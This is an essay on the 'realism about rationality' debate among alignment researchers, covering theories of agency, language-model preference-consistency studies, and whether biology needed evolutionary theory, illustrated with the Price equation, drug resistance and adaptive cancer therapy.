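If carriers of a gene variant leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, the variant spreads from 1% of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. The equation behind this figure is exact, and biologists can use it without knowing why carriers do better, because they can count offspring.

A theory of agency could be exact about how goals and beliefs lead to choices, even if nobody can calculate a system's goals from its parts. Shah accepted this sort of theory in principle, saying that a complicated input is fine as long as people can estimate it well in practice. But an AI system's goals are harder to estimate than a fox's fitness, because developers most need to know what the system would do in situations that haven't happened yet.

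### The limit of perfect rationality

In a 2020 comment that he considered a better summary of his view than the essay, Ngo distinguished understanding how something functions from understanding its nature. People can learn how electricity functions by measuring circuits, without knowing what electricity is. They will find, for example, that a 12-volt battery drives 2 amperes through a 6-ohm resistor. The discovery that a current is a flow of electrons explains its nature. Ngo thought knowing this also helps with cases that seem puzzling in terms of voltage and resistance alone. He therefore thought that, in the long run, understanding really well how something functions requires understanding its nature too.

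He had previously thought MIRI was trying to understand how intelligence functions, a question he would have left to cognitive science and machine learning. Demski persuaded him that MIRI was trying to understand the nature of intelligence. But he still disliked what he saw as MIRI's approach, analysing mathematically what happens as intelligence increases without limit. He counted AIXI, logical induction and decision theory as examples of this approach.

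Reasoning about limiting cases has worked in physics, where Einstein used thought experiments about the limit of increasing speed. Ngo asked whether this method would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. One could have started from a rough idea of fitness and thought about organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. Thomas Malthus arguably did something similar when he considered long-run population growth. But Ngo suspected that the key insights came mainly from observing particular organisms, and he thought that "perfect fitness" makes no sense even now that we have the theory.

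This leaves two separate questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of intelligence will be. The second is whether perfect rationality is well defined under the best understanding anyone will ever have. Ngo kept the name "realism about rationality" for the second because people who talk about rationality usually assume an ideal, whereas they can say that one thing is more intelligent than another without believing in a perfect intelligence.

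For AI safety, he thought the core disagreement was about how much we can learn from the limit about the AGIs we are worried about. A limit can be well defined even if we can learn very little from it. For example, a model of a frictionless pendulum is good for predicting how the pendulum in a well-made clock will swing, but not how one would move in treacle. Theorists who study ideal agents therefore need to show both that the ideal makes sense and that AGI will be close enough to it.

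### Demski's reply

Demski thought Ngo's essay had attacked a straw man. He thought agency was closer to fitness than to momentum, and he still wanted a theory of it, much as biologists have a theory of evolution. (Whether biologists need that theory was also disputed.) He thought Ngo would have come closer to a real disagreement by contrasting momentum with the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help someone when others are present. Demski expected theories of agency to be like evolutionary models, which are quite mathematical even though they make assumptions that everyone knows are false, such as that generations never overlap.

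Demski partly agreed with Ngo about the limit, and acknowledged that agent foundations may have overemphasized it. But he strongly disagreed about logical induction, which he saw as a way of making rationality more bounded because it describes how a reasoner with limited time should improve. He saw embedded agency as continuing the same project. He wrote that researchers inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory, and that agent foundations tries to break the idea down and fit it into the physical world.

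Ngo doubted that people could make much progress by starting with an ideal and making it more realistic. He thought that if the ideal is incoherent, a more modest version probably won't help. His example was AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, though he cautioned that he knew almost nothing about it. Demski also disliked AIXItl, but he thought the ideal had already been useful. He noted that probability theory began with gambling, and that maximising expected value is still a sensible way to make many decisions.

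The rule is also a bad ideal in some cases, and theorists have repaired it with more theory. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet on a coin that wins 60% of the time, and each win pays the amount staked. Maximising expected money means staking everything on every toss, which leaves the gambler with nothing after ten tosses more than 99% of the time. Demski mentioned a better rule, Kelly betting, which maximises the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money and here means staking 20% of it each time.

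Logical induction is an awkward case for both sides because its inventors intended it for reasoners with limited time but concede that it is impractical.

### A theory as neat as electromagnetism

Filan was willing to defend more of the view Ngo had described. He believed that there is a neat mathematical theory of ideal rationality that is relevant in practice, and he expected there to be a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as the theory of electromagnetism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses that term broadly, for models of effective behaviour that weaken or reject the idealised conditions of perfect rationality.

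This claim is a little less bold than it sounds, because people can't apply electromagnetism without measuring things. Filan gave the example of permittivity, which describes how a material responds to an electric field. The force between two charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ at a distance *r* is

$$F = \frac{q_1 q_2}{4\pi\varepsilon r^2}$$

The permittivity *ε* of water is about 80 times that of empty space, so the force is about 80 times weaker in water. The law has the same form in both cases, but the factor of 80 doesn't follow from it. Applying Filan's theory of rationality to a particular machine could likewise require facts about that machine.

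He also considered what he would do if he were wrong and theories of rationality could be only about as precise as theories of liberalism, or of why England had an industrial revolution when it did. He would be more interested in empirical work on deep learning and less interested in learning theory and probabilistic forecasting. He would also be less hopeful about an ideal theory of decisions and reasoning, and would instead look for something higher-level to study that mathematics could describe better. Demski agreed that such a limit on precision would make a big difference, but he didn't expect it. When pressed, Filan wasn't sure whether rationality would end up closer to electromagnetism or to the mathematical theory of populations.

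Demski doubted that a theory of bounded rationality could be so neat, because even AIXI depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of programming language. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If switching languages makes one hypothesis 30 bits longer and leaves its rival unchanged, the odds between them shift by a factor of

$$2^{30} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

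Evidence can overcome this disadvantage. If each observation favours the disadvantaged hypothesis by two to one, 30 observations cancel the effect. But an agent may have to act before it has made that many, and the theory doesn't specify which language it should start with. Demski added that a theory closer to practice than logical induction would also have to depend on the agent's hardware. Filan admitted that the choice of language troubled him. He hoped theorists could specify more exactly how much computation a system has and make that an input to the theory.

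### Working mathematics with fuzzy concepts

Kosoy thought that people can do good mathematics with concepts that have no crisp definition. She pointed out that even momentum is not well defined in some curved space-times, including, she said, our own. "Atom" and "demand" are much fuzzier, but physicists and economists still build useful models with them. *Physics and Vagueness*, a philosophical paper, supports her on physics. It argues that physics is full of vagueness, which arises when a model breaks down, and that vague concepts behave as they do because our models can tolerate faults.

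One could reply that "agent" is harder to define exactly than "atom", because its meaning has grown haphazardly. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* argues that this happened to "cooperation". People first used the word for a practice in one situation, then extended it to situations that seemed similar, until it covered an irregular cluster of cases that no formula is likely to match. But scientists often replace an everyday concept instead of matching it. For example, the exact concept of temperature in physics doesn't match how hot things feel, since metal feels colder than wood when both are at room temperature. The fuzziness of "agent" may therefore do little harm if a new concept works better. Fuzziness would matter more in "what people want", because an AI that pursued a neat replacement for human values would be pursuing the wrong thing.

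Kosoy also expected simple theories of general classes of things rather than of arbitrary members of those classes. There can be a fairly simple theory of what shapes continents tend to have, but nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those on all the planets. She compared a human brain to Africa and intelligence in general to continents in general. If she was right, the messiness of brains, which had impressed Ngo, would be no evidence against a simple theory of possible minds.

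She imagined this theory as the bottom floor of a tower. It could include some limits on computation, such as requiring a method to run in polynomial time, because these don't depend much on the type of computer. Exact running times do, so claims about them belong on a higher, messier floor. The details of the hardware, the goals and the physical environment are higher still.

A commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a trick for multiplying two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to larger tables reduces the number of steps to about

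$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}$$

Mathematicians have since reduced the exponent to below 2.4, using far more complicated methods. The best algorithms for intelligence might similarly be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them. Kosoy replied that there may be a best method of multiplying tables that people can understand, or an endless series of better and more complicated ones, but mathematicians could probably prove which is true. A theory of intelligence could likewise define intelligence and describe how it depends on a program's length and running time, even if people couldn't understand the most intelligent programs.

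An exact theory of rational agency would be real knowledge, but developers couldn't use it to determine whether the incomprehensible program they had just trained was safe. Kosoy answered that the right level of abstraction depends on the danger. An engineer who worries that an aeroplane will break apart needs mechanics, and one who worries about lightning needs electromagnetism. She thought that AI risk comes from Goodhart's law, which applies to optimisers in general, and that people therefore need the general theory to deal with it.

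This last step is doubtful, because a problem can occur in every machine and still have solutions that depend on the machine. Friction is very general, for example, but engineers mostly manage it with lubricants and measurements of particular materials. Kosoy's argument works only if developers won't be able to test their solutions safely, which is Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try.

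### Does the agent model itself mislead people?

Ngo's critics mostly agreed that agency is a real thing that a theory could describe. Alex Flint, then an independent researcher, thought people had begun to confuse our model of agency with the thing it describes. He wrote that we observe some parts of the world having unusual influence over the future. On Earth, these are about eight billion lumps of matter that we call humans. The agent model is one way to make sense of them. It describes an unchanging algorithm that receives observations from an environment and sends actions back, and leaves out the sensors, the muscles or motors, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm.

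Flint considered the agent model a good one that has proved useful in many fields. He worried that it is so useful that people have stopped looking for other models and can no longer tell which features belong to the world and which to the model. He compared this to modelling a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that one forgets the two differ. The mistake could also be self-fulfilling. People who believe that they are agents deep down will assume that any intelligent machine must be one too, and may build machines that really are agents and take over the world.

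Demski and Garrabrant had already rejected part of this model, the sharp line between agent and environment. But Flint's complaint also applies to Emmy, since people who study her still ask how an agent should choose. He wanted a second way of looking at the same phenomenon but didn't have one to offer. A sympathetic commenter thought the point was underappreciated but also struggled to say what to do about it.

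### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers can test how well expected utility theory, one version of the agent model, describes a language model. The theory represents an agent's goals by giving every outcome a number, called its utility. To run the test, they can ask the language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, find the utilities that best fit its choices, and check whether those utilities predict its other choices.

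*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, made between outcomes involving religion, animals, countries and policy. On held-out pairs, the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on average. The lowest figure for any model on any topic was 88.9%, where guessing would get about half right. By this measure, a single ranking describes each model's choices on each topic very well.

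*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a stricter test. In a common type of theory, each option *i* has a fixed score *θ*<sub>i</sub>, random noise *ε*<sub>i</sub> disturbs it, and the model picks whichever option comes out higher:

$$\text{choose } i \text{ over } j \text{ if } \theta_i + \epsilon_i > \theta_j + \epsilon_j$$

On this theory, any apparent inconsistency is just noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every option and is independent from one option to the next, the probabilities must follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Write *p*<sub>ij</sub> for the probability of choosing *i* over *j*. Then

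$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij},\, p_{jk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Under theories of this type, a model that prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. The researchers compared the violations they observed with those that chance would produce under any such theory. They found significant violations in every model and dataset, which no single ranking with this kind of noise could account for.

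The two results are compatible. If the model in the example preferred A to C only 60% of the time, the ranking A > B > C would still match its more common choice in all three pairs, but the percentages would break the rule. A model can produce such percentages by switching between several rankings, each of them consistent. For instance, if it uses A > B > C 50% of the time, B > C > A 30% and C > A > B 20%, it prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% and A to C only 50%.

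The results for financial choices are also mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios. Preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were rare. On a measure where 1 means no cycles, scores ranged from 0.957 for Qwen 3 (8B), a small model, to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models. But models didn't always treat identical portfolios alike, and they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an assumption in theories of probabilistic choice that adding a third option doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the first two.

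Violating that assumption needn't be irrational. Someone who takes a car and a red bus equally often may still take the car half the time after a blue bus, identical except for its color, is introduced, and split the other half evenly between the buses. The car is then twice as likely as the red bus, where before they were equally likely. So this failure counts against a convenient statistical assumption more than against the idea that the models have coherent goals.

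*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which six models estimated numerically what a person would want, such as how much the person would pay for an item, in cases involving flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. These are judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are weak evidence about what a model itself prefers. They still matter for alignment, because a system that uses such estimates to act for people may be serving preferences that nobody could have.

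Even perfectly consistent choices would be weak evidence of agency. A printed list of restaurant ratings never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, but it isn't trying to get anything. An agent's preferences also have to affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle calls the result a "utility-behavior gap".

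None of this settles whether perfect rationality makes sense as a limit, since today's models may be far from it. The scores for preference cycles fit the idea that models are approaching it, as the lowest belonged to a small model and the highest to larger ones, but all the scores were so high that there was little room for differences to show. A trend would also be hard to interpret, because developers train models on human writing and then adjust their answers. Either step could make models more consistent, even if intelligence doesn't tend towards consistency by itself.

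The experiments bear more directly on Shah's condition that people must be able to estimate a theory's inputs. If a model switches between several rankings, "the model's utility function" is the wrong thing to estimate, even if the theory that uses it is good. Demski could accept this, since he already wants to break the notion of an agent into parts. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to apply the unmodified standard theory of rational choice to neural networks.

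In 2018, Ngo asked whether treating people as consistent agents is like using Newtonian physics, which works well except in extreme cases, or like cave dwellers using everyday intuitions to reason about space. Treating today's language models as consistent agents correctly predicts most of their simple choices but fails in systematic ways. Physicists can calculate when the errors of Newtonian physics become large, but nobody can yet do this for predictions of a language model's preferences, least of all in situations unlike those researchers have tested.

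## Do biologists need evolutionary theory, and what would that show?

Demski started an argument about biology when he compared a theory of agency with the theory of evolution. If biologists can do good work without thinking about evolution, perhaps safety researchers can do good work without a theory of agency. The participants argued mostly from general knowledge, so their claims need checking against the history of biology and medicine.

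### Who said what

Demski wrote "biologists don't need to know about evolution" to sum up the view of people who doubt MIRI's research. He imagined it as their reply to MIRI's side telling biologists that they should want to invent evolution, because animals resemble each other in so many ways and somebody ought to explain why.

Shah, one of the doubters, did not accept the sentence as written. He later edited his comment to say that he had read "evolution" as "reproductive fitness". He agreed that biologists can mostly do without a mathematical understanding of what makes particular organisms fit, but not that they can do without natural selection and genetics. In his own version of the argument, what makes animals fit is a fascinating question, but a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them. This is a claim about the best use of a researcher's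 time, and it doesn't imply that the theory is worthless.

Shah also thought that theories of fitness had done far less than physics to help people build big things. His example was GPS, which depends on relativity. The clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, and light travels about 11 km in that time, so GPS would soon be useless if engineers ignored the effect. But Shah struggled to name any way that insights about fitness affect ordinary people. DNA has plenty of applications, but he counted it among the things that people can describe exactly.

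Ben Pace, another participant, thought much of this was false. He compared biologists to a programmer who is given a huge amount of code with weird outputs and has to make it work better. The job is easier if the programmer knows which company wrote the code, why and how it was written, and what the company's other code looks like. Biologists gained similar knowledge when they learned that a gradual process had shaped each part of an organism for reproduction. Pace was willing to bet that the idea of natural selection had been revolutionary in the history of medicine, though he was guessing at what he would find if he looked into it.

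Shah replied that the mathematics of natural selection, together with the theory of genes, had probably been very influential in medicine because it makes precise predictions. But he doubted that Pace's general insight would have achieved much without the mathematics. Another commenter objected that nobody would have found the mathematics without the insight, so the insight deserves some of the credit. Shah explained that he wanted to separate the two because he took Demski to be hoping for a theory of rationality that would be useful without ever becoming exact. He was therefore asking what an inexact theory of evolution would have achieved by itself.

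History provides a partial test, because biologists had Darwin's theory from 1859 but little of the mathematics until Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright developed it between about 1918 and 1932. Medicine gained something from the theory in those decades, though less than Pace's bet would suggest. In 1882, the zoologist Élie Metchnikoff was studying how simple animals digest food inside individual cells, partly to work out what the earliest animals had been like. He suspected that in more complicated animals such cells had come to serve as a defence. He pushed thorns into transparent starfish larvae and watched mobile cells gather around them. This experiment began the study of cellular immunity. Other researchers had already seen bacteria inside white blood cells, but many thought the cells were helping to spread the infection. Metchnikoff's evolutionary reasoning, which used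 no equations, gave him a better interpretation.

### Breeding, antibiotics and timescales

Daniel Filan offered some everyday examples: crops and farm animals that people have bred for useful qualities, doctors' advice not to take antibiotics unnecessarily, and children's tendency to turn out like their parents. Shah answered that people had bred animals and noticed family resemblances long before anyone understood evolution. He found the antibiotics example plausible, though he wanted to know more about its history. He suspected people would have worked out the same advice without the theory, but more slowly and with more deaths.

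He thought this favoured the other side. If an inexact theory can save people from having to learn through deaths, it helps when they have to get everything right the first time. He made his concession about a sudden jump in AI capabilities for this reason.

Filan then realised that Shah had been talking about people's understanding of evolution, whereas he had been thinking of evolution itself. He still suspected that the theory was fundamental to biology. He thought that if it had done little for human welfare, that was because most of its applications involve very long periods.

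Demski gave the same explanation in more detail. He argued that exactness can't be what makes a theory useful, because medicine has enormous practical consequences even though the rest of biology is about as messy as fitness, and astronomy has few industrial applications even though it is very exact. He thought timescale explained more. If people sent ships to seed nearby planets with life to benefit their distant descendants, they would badly need to know how the organisms would evolve. He concluded that people should ask whether a theory of rationality is the sort of thing that applies to building intelligent machines, rather than how often abstract theories turn out to be useful.

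He also denied that nobody can build on a concept like fitness, and mentioned the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Its best-known result is Hamilton's rule. Roughly, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely related they are. For full siblings, *r* is ½, so a gene that costs its bearer one offspring spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. Shah said he had been ignoring work of this kind. He had pictured a theory about as precise as theories of liberalism, and he thought Ngo's essay would have been better without the example of fitness.

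By the end, Demski had made clear that he was claiming "there's a theory of evolution out there" for rational agency. Shah called this a crux between them, then took the word back. He said that discovering such a theory exists would change his views significantly, but not his view on whether MIRI's work was the best use of additional effort.

### What biologists put into the Price equation

Filan had also asked why anyone was treating evolution as inexact, since it includes mathematics such as the Price equation. George Price published this equation in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of any trait *z* from one generation to the next:

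$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *w* is the number of descendants an individual leaves, and a bar means an average. The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more descendants. The other term accounts for descendants that differ from their parents, where Δ*z* is that difference.

Suppose that 10% of the bacteria in a patient are resistant to an antibiotic. During treatment, each resistant bacterium leaves 2 descendants and each of the others leaves 1. Let *z* be 1 for a resistant bacterium and 0 for any other, so that the average of *z* is the resistant share. If descendants always resemble their parents, the last term is zero, and

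$$\bar{w} = 0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.1$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) = \operatorname{E}(wz) - \bar{w}\,\bar{z} = 0.2 - 0.11 = 0.09$$

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{0.09}{1.1} \approx 0.082$$

The resistant share therefore rises from 10% to about 18%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 bacteria, the 10 resistant ones leave 20 descendants and the other 90 leave 90, so 20 of the 110 descendants, or about 18%, are resistant.

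The other term matters if some descendants lose the trait. Bacteria often carry resistance genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that a dividing cell may fail to pass on. If 5% of the resistant bacteria's descendants lose the plasmid, 19 of the 110 are resistant, or about 17%.

None of this explains why a resistant bacterium leaves twice as many descendants. A microbiologist finds that out by growing both kinds with the drug and counting them. The numbers also change with the surroundings. Without the drug, resistance may slow a bacterium's growth. If resistant bacteria leave 0.9 descendants on average and the others still leave 1, the resistant share falls from 10% to about 9% under the same equation.

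Both sides can therefore cite the Price equation. Filan is right that it is exact mathematics about evolution. Shah can accept this and still say that fitness is messy, because biologists measure fitness and put it into the equation instead of deriving it from an organism's traits. Biologists can at least estimate fitness in bacteria, which meets Shah's condition that people can estimate a theory's inputs.

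### What people achieved without the theory

Shah was right about breeding. Robert Bakewell bred improved sheep in Leicestershire in the 18th century, and Darwin later began *On the Origin of Species* with a chapter on domestic animals and plants that drew heavily on what breeders had told him.

But the breeders' descendants learned from theory in turn. In the 20th century, animal scientists began to predict the results of selection with the breeder's equation:

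$$R = h^2 S$$

*S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, *h*² is the heritability (the fraction of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on), and *R* is how far the offspring exceed the old average. If a flock averages 4 kg of wool per sheep, the chosen parents average 5 kg and the heritability is 0.4, a farmer should expect the offspring to average 4.4 kg. Bakewell could improve sheep without this equation, but his successors could use it to decide which traits were worth selecting for and to estimate how much progress to expect.

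Vaccination also predates Darwin's book. Edward Jenner inoculated a boy with cowpox to protect him from smallpox in 1796, 63 years earlier. In the 1880s, Louis Pasteur and his colleagues weakened the microbe that causes a disease of pigs by passing it repeatedly through rabbits. A biologist would now say that they had selected microbes for growing in rabbits, which made the microbes less able to harm pigs, but Pasteur's group only needed to notice that the method worked.

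Penicillin depended on a chance observation as well. In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed bacteria on a culture plate, and chemists and doctors in Oxford later turned the active substance into a drug. Fleming's warning about resistance also supports Shah's guess that people would have learned about resistance anyway. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, he said that it was not difficult to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little penicillin to kill them, and that patients who took too little might do the same. He could have learned this from his culture plates without any theory of evolution.

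### Skell's survey

The doubters' case has a precedent in biology. In his 2005 essay *Why Do We Invoke Darwin?*, published in The Scientist, Philip Skell, a retired chemistry professor and member of the US National Academy of Sciences, disputed the claim that evolutionary theory is the cornerstone of modern experimental biology. He had asked more than seventy eminent researchers whether they would have done their work differently if they had thought Darwin's theory was wrong, and reported that they all said no. He also reviewed major discoveries of the previous century, such as the double helix, and concluded that the theory had not guided them. He thought biologists had added it afterwards as a gloss.

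Skell quoted Adam Wilkins, editor of the general biology journal *BioEssays*, who had written in 2000 that most biologists "can conduct their work quite happily without particular reference to evolutionary ideas". One reply, *From the Quote Mines* (2005), reproduces the passage and accuses Skell of selective quotation. Wilkins had said in the same sentence that most biologists would probably agree that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. He went on to suggest that the neglect of evolutionary ideas might be ending. Even so, he did believe that most biologists could work without them.

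*Is evolution the cornerstone of experimental biology?* (2005) points out that Skell was not a biologist, or even a biochemist, and so had no business asking why "we" invoke Darwin. This is a reason to be careful with his account of how discoveries happened, but it doesn't affect the survey much, since the answers came from other people. The question he asked is a bigger problem. Someone who works out the structure of a protein may never think about natural selection, yet choose to study yeast because yeast and humans inherited similar proteins from a common ancestor. If asked whether they would have worked differently, they might well say no without having considered why results from yeast apply to people.

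In *Why we invoke Darwin*, a letter to the same magazine, Daniels said the essay highlights the difference between proximate and ultimate causes. A proximate cause is the mechanism that produces something now, and an ultimate cause is the evolutionary history that explains why the mechanism exists. For example, a person shivers because the brain responds to cold by making the muscles contract, and people have this response because ancestors who kept warm left more descendants. Most laboratory biology is about mechanisms, so, unsurprisingly, it seldom involves evolution. Shah's question about antidepressants is also about a mechanism. Whether his comparison is fair to agent foundations depends on whether alignment is a question about mechanisms too, which the biology can't show.

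Skell also argued about the kind of science that evolution belongs to, contrasting historical science with contemporary, experimental science in a message that Davis posted to a mailing list for him (*Message from Phil Skell*, 2005). In a later article for Forbes, he credited the growth of modern medicine, agriculture and technology to the separation of the experimental sciences from history and philosophy. *Forbes loses it again over evolution* (2009) responds with the example of *Tiktaalik*, a fossil with features of both fish and land animals. Its discoverers worked out roughly how old such an animal should be, looked for exposed rocks of that age, and found it in Arctic Canada. They used evolutionary theory to decide where to dig, which helped palaeontology but not medicine.

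Skell's division also fails for the examples that matter most here, because bacteria evolve within days and researchers can watch this happen in a laboratory. His essay questioned the evidence for evolution too, arguing that nobody had found credible ancestors of the animals that appear suddenly in Cambrian rocks. Safety researchers who doubt the value of agent foundations don't need to doubt evolution, since a theory can be true and still be of little use to most people in a laboratory.

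### Slowing down resistance

Drug resistance is the easiest place to look for practical benefits of evolutionary theory, because the targeted organisms evolve quickly enough to affect treatment. In *'Evolution-Proofing' Antibacterials*, Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli (2014) call resistance "evolution in action" and argue that evolutionary theory offers clues about how to prevent it, or at least slow it.

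One method is to give two drugs together. Suppose that one tuberculosis bacterium in a million is resistant to drug A, one in a million is resistant to drug B, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently. A patient with a billion bacteria then has about a thousand that would survive either drug alone. The expected number that would survive both is

$$10^{9} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 0.001$$

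Doctors began combining drugs against tuberculosis around 1950, after streptomycin had failed in many patients who took it alone. The calculation explains why combinations work so well, but it came after those failures.

Insect-resistant crops are a better example of theory being used in time. In 1996, seed companies began selling cotton that makes its own insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. US regulators required growers to plant some land, known as a refuge, with ordinary cotton before the pests had become resistant to the new crop, because models of natural selection predicted that they would.

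Suppose that one copy in a thousand of some gene in the insect population confers resistance, and that an insect needs two copies to survive on the crop. If the insects mate at random, the fraction of survivors is

$$0.001^2 = 0.000001$$

On a farm without a refuge, these one-in-a-million survivors have only each other to mate with, so all their offspring are resistant. Near a refuge, they mostly mate with ordinary insects, so almost all their offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene, and the crop kills them.

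In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, a major cotton pest called the pink bollworm stayed vulnerable for more than a decade. In western India, where farmers planted few, it became resistant within several years. The two places differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the theory had predicted the difference in resistance. People used the theory to prevent a failure that would have been hard to reverse, which makes this the closest case in biology to what supporters of agent foundations hope for. But to use the theory, someone had to measure how much insecticide the plants made and whether it killed insects with one copy of the resistance gene.

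Without measurements, the same theory can support opposite advice. For decades, doctors told patients to finish every course of antibiotics to prevent resistance, reasoning that stopping early leaves the hardiest bacteria alive. In 2017, Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that this advice is wrong for many common infections, because every extra day of treatment also favours resistant strains among the normally harmless bacteria on the skin and in the gut, some of which can later cause disease. Both arguments appeal to natural selection, and doctors need clinical trials to learn which effect is larger for a given infection. Shah expects a theory of agency to cause this sort of trouble, in which someone reasons sensibly from an inexact theory and still gets the practical question wrong.

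### Influenza and cancer

Influenza viruses evolve to escape the immunity people have from earlier infections and vaccines. Every February, the World Health Organization recommends which strains the next northern winter's vaccine should contain. Manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine, so the organization's advisers have to judge long before the season begins which strains will be common. They rely mainly on samples from patients and on laboratory tests of how well antibodies against one strain recognise another.

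Evolutionary theory can add a forecast. Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model in 2014 that predicts each strain's future share *x*′ from its present share *x* and an estimated fitness *f*:

$$x'_i = \frac{x_i\,e^{f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{f_j}}$$

Łuksza and Lässig estimated fitness from the virus's genes. A strain scored higher for mutations that helped it escape people's antibodies and lower for mutations elsewhere that were likely to damage it. So biologists can sometimes estimate fitness without waiting to count descendants, though Łuksza and Lässig still needed data from past seasons to decide how heavily to weight each kind of mutation.

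Mistakes in choosing flu vaccine strains remain common. In the winter of 2014–15, most viruses of the main subtype in the United States had drifted from the vaccine strain, and vaccination reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by only about 19%. Health authorities can tolerate such mistakes because they choose new strains every year.

Cancer cells in a tumour also evolve. Doctors have traditionally given as much of a drug as the patient can bear, to kill as many cells as possible. If some cells are already resistant, this also kills their competitors. In a simple model, where *R* and *S* are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells and *K* is the largest number the tumour's surroundings can support, each resistant cell multiplies at the rate

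$$r\left(1 - \frac{R+S}{K}\right)$$

Suppose *K* is 100 units and the tumor contains 1 unit of resistant cells and 79 of sensitive cells. The resistant cells multiply at 0.2*r*. If the drug removes all the sensitive cells, they multiply at 0.99*r*, almost five times as fast. Adaptive therapy is meant to avoid this by stopping treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive.

Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues tested the idea on men with advanced prostate cancer and published their results in 2022. They gave 17 men a drug called abiraterone until PSA, a blood marker of the cancer, fell below half its original level. They then stopped the drug until PSA returned to its original level, and repeated the cycle. They compared these men with 16 others who were eligible for the trial but chose continuous treatment.

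| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

The men on adaptive therapy also spent an average of 46% of the trial off the drug. These differences are large, but the groups were tiny and the men had chosen their own treatment, so those who entered the trial may have been healthier or different in some other way. In an earlier trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,535 men with metastatic prostate cancer to continuous or intermittent hormone treatment. Median survival was 5.8 years with continuous treatment and 5.1 years with intermittent treatment, a difference too uncertain to show which was better. Supporters of adaptive therapy reply that those men had seven months of treatment before their first break, long enough to kill most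 of the sensitive cells. That is reasonable, but only a larger randomised trial of the adaptive schedule can confirm it.

The abiraterone trial also suggests that a theory can be useful without being exact. Zhang and colleagues concluded from patient data that the relative strength of competition between the two kinds of cell, a key quantity in their model, was two to three times as large as they had assumed. If the treatment worked as well as it seemed to, it worked despite this error, because the general idea of preserving competitors was sound. Shah could fairly count adaptive therapy as only one level above the theory, since the model directly describes the cells that doctors are treating.

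### Evolution under other names

Researchers may use evolutionary ideas without saying so, which would make surveys like Skell's hard to interpret. *Evolution by Any Other Name* (Antonovics, Abbate and colleagues, 2007) compared 15 papers on antimicrobial resistance from mainly evolutionary journals with 15 from medical journals. The researchers read each paper in full and counted the words used for evolutionary processes.

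| Wording | Evolutionary journals | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| "Evolution" and related forms | 65.8% | 2.7% |
| The same, plus technical terms such as "selection" | 79.1% | 17.8% |
| "Emerge", "spread" or "increase" | 7.5% | 60.0% |

Ten of the 15 medical papers never used the word "evolution", but Antonovics and colleagues found that the medical papers generally described the process competently, with only rare lapses, such as a statement that bacteria "had learned to resist antibiotics". They found no sign that medical researchers denied that evolution was happening, and attributed the wording mostly to habit. Some researchers may also think of evolution as slow and long past. There were also rumours of political pressure. One researcher told them of being urged to replace "the evolution of sex" in the title of a grant proposal with "the advantage of bi-parental genomic recombination".

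The pattern may be stronger in cancer research. *A systematic review of differential rate of use of the word "evolve" across fields* cites an earlier finding that only 1% of abstracts on cancer relapse and resistance to treatment used evolutionary language.

So a doctor who says that resistance "emerged" under treatment may understand natural selection well. This weakens Skell's inference from what researchers say to what they need. But the study can't establish how many medical researchers depend on evolutionary theory, because Antonovics and colleagues deliberately picked papers that were obviously about evolution. They left out papers on the biochemistry of resistance or on how the drugs work, where someone like Skell would expect to find researchers who never use the theory.

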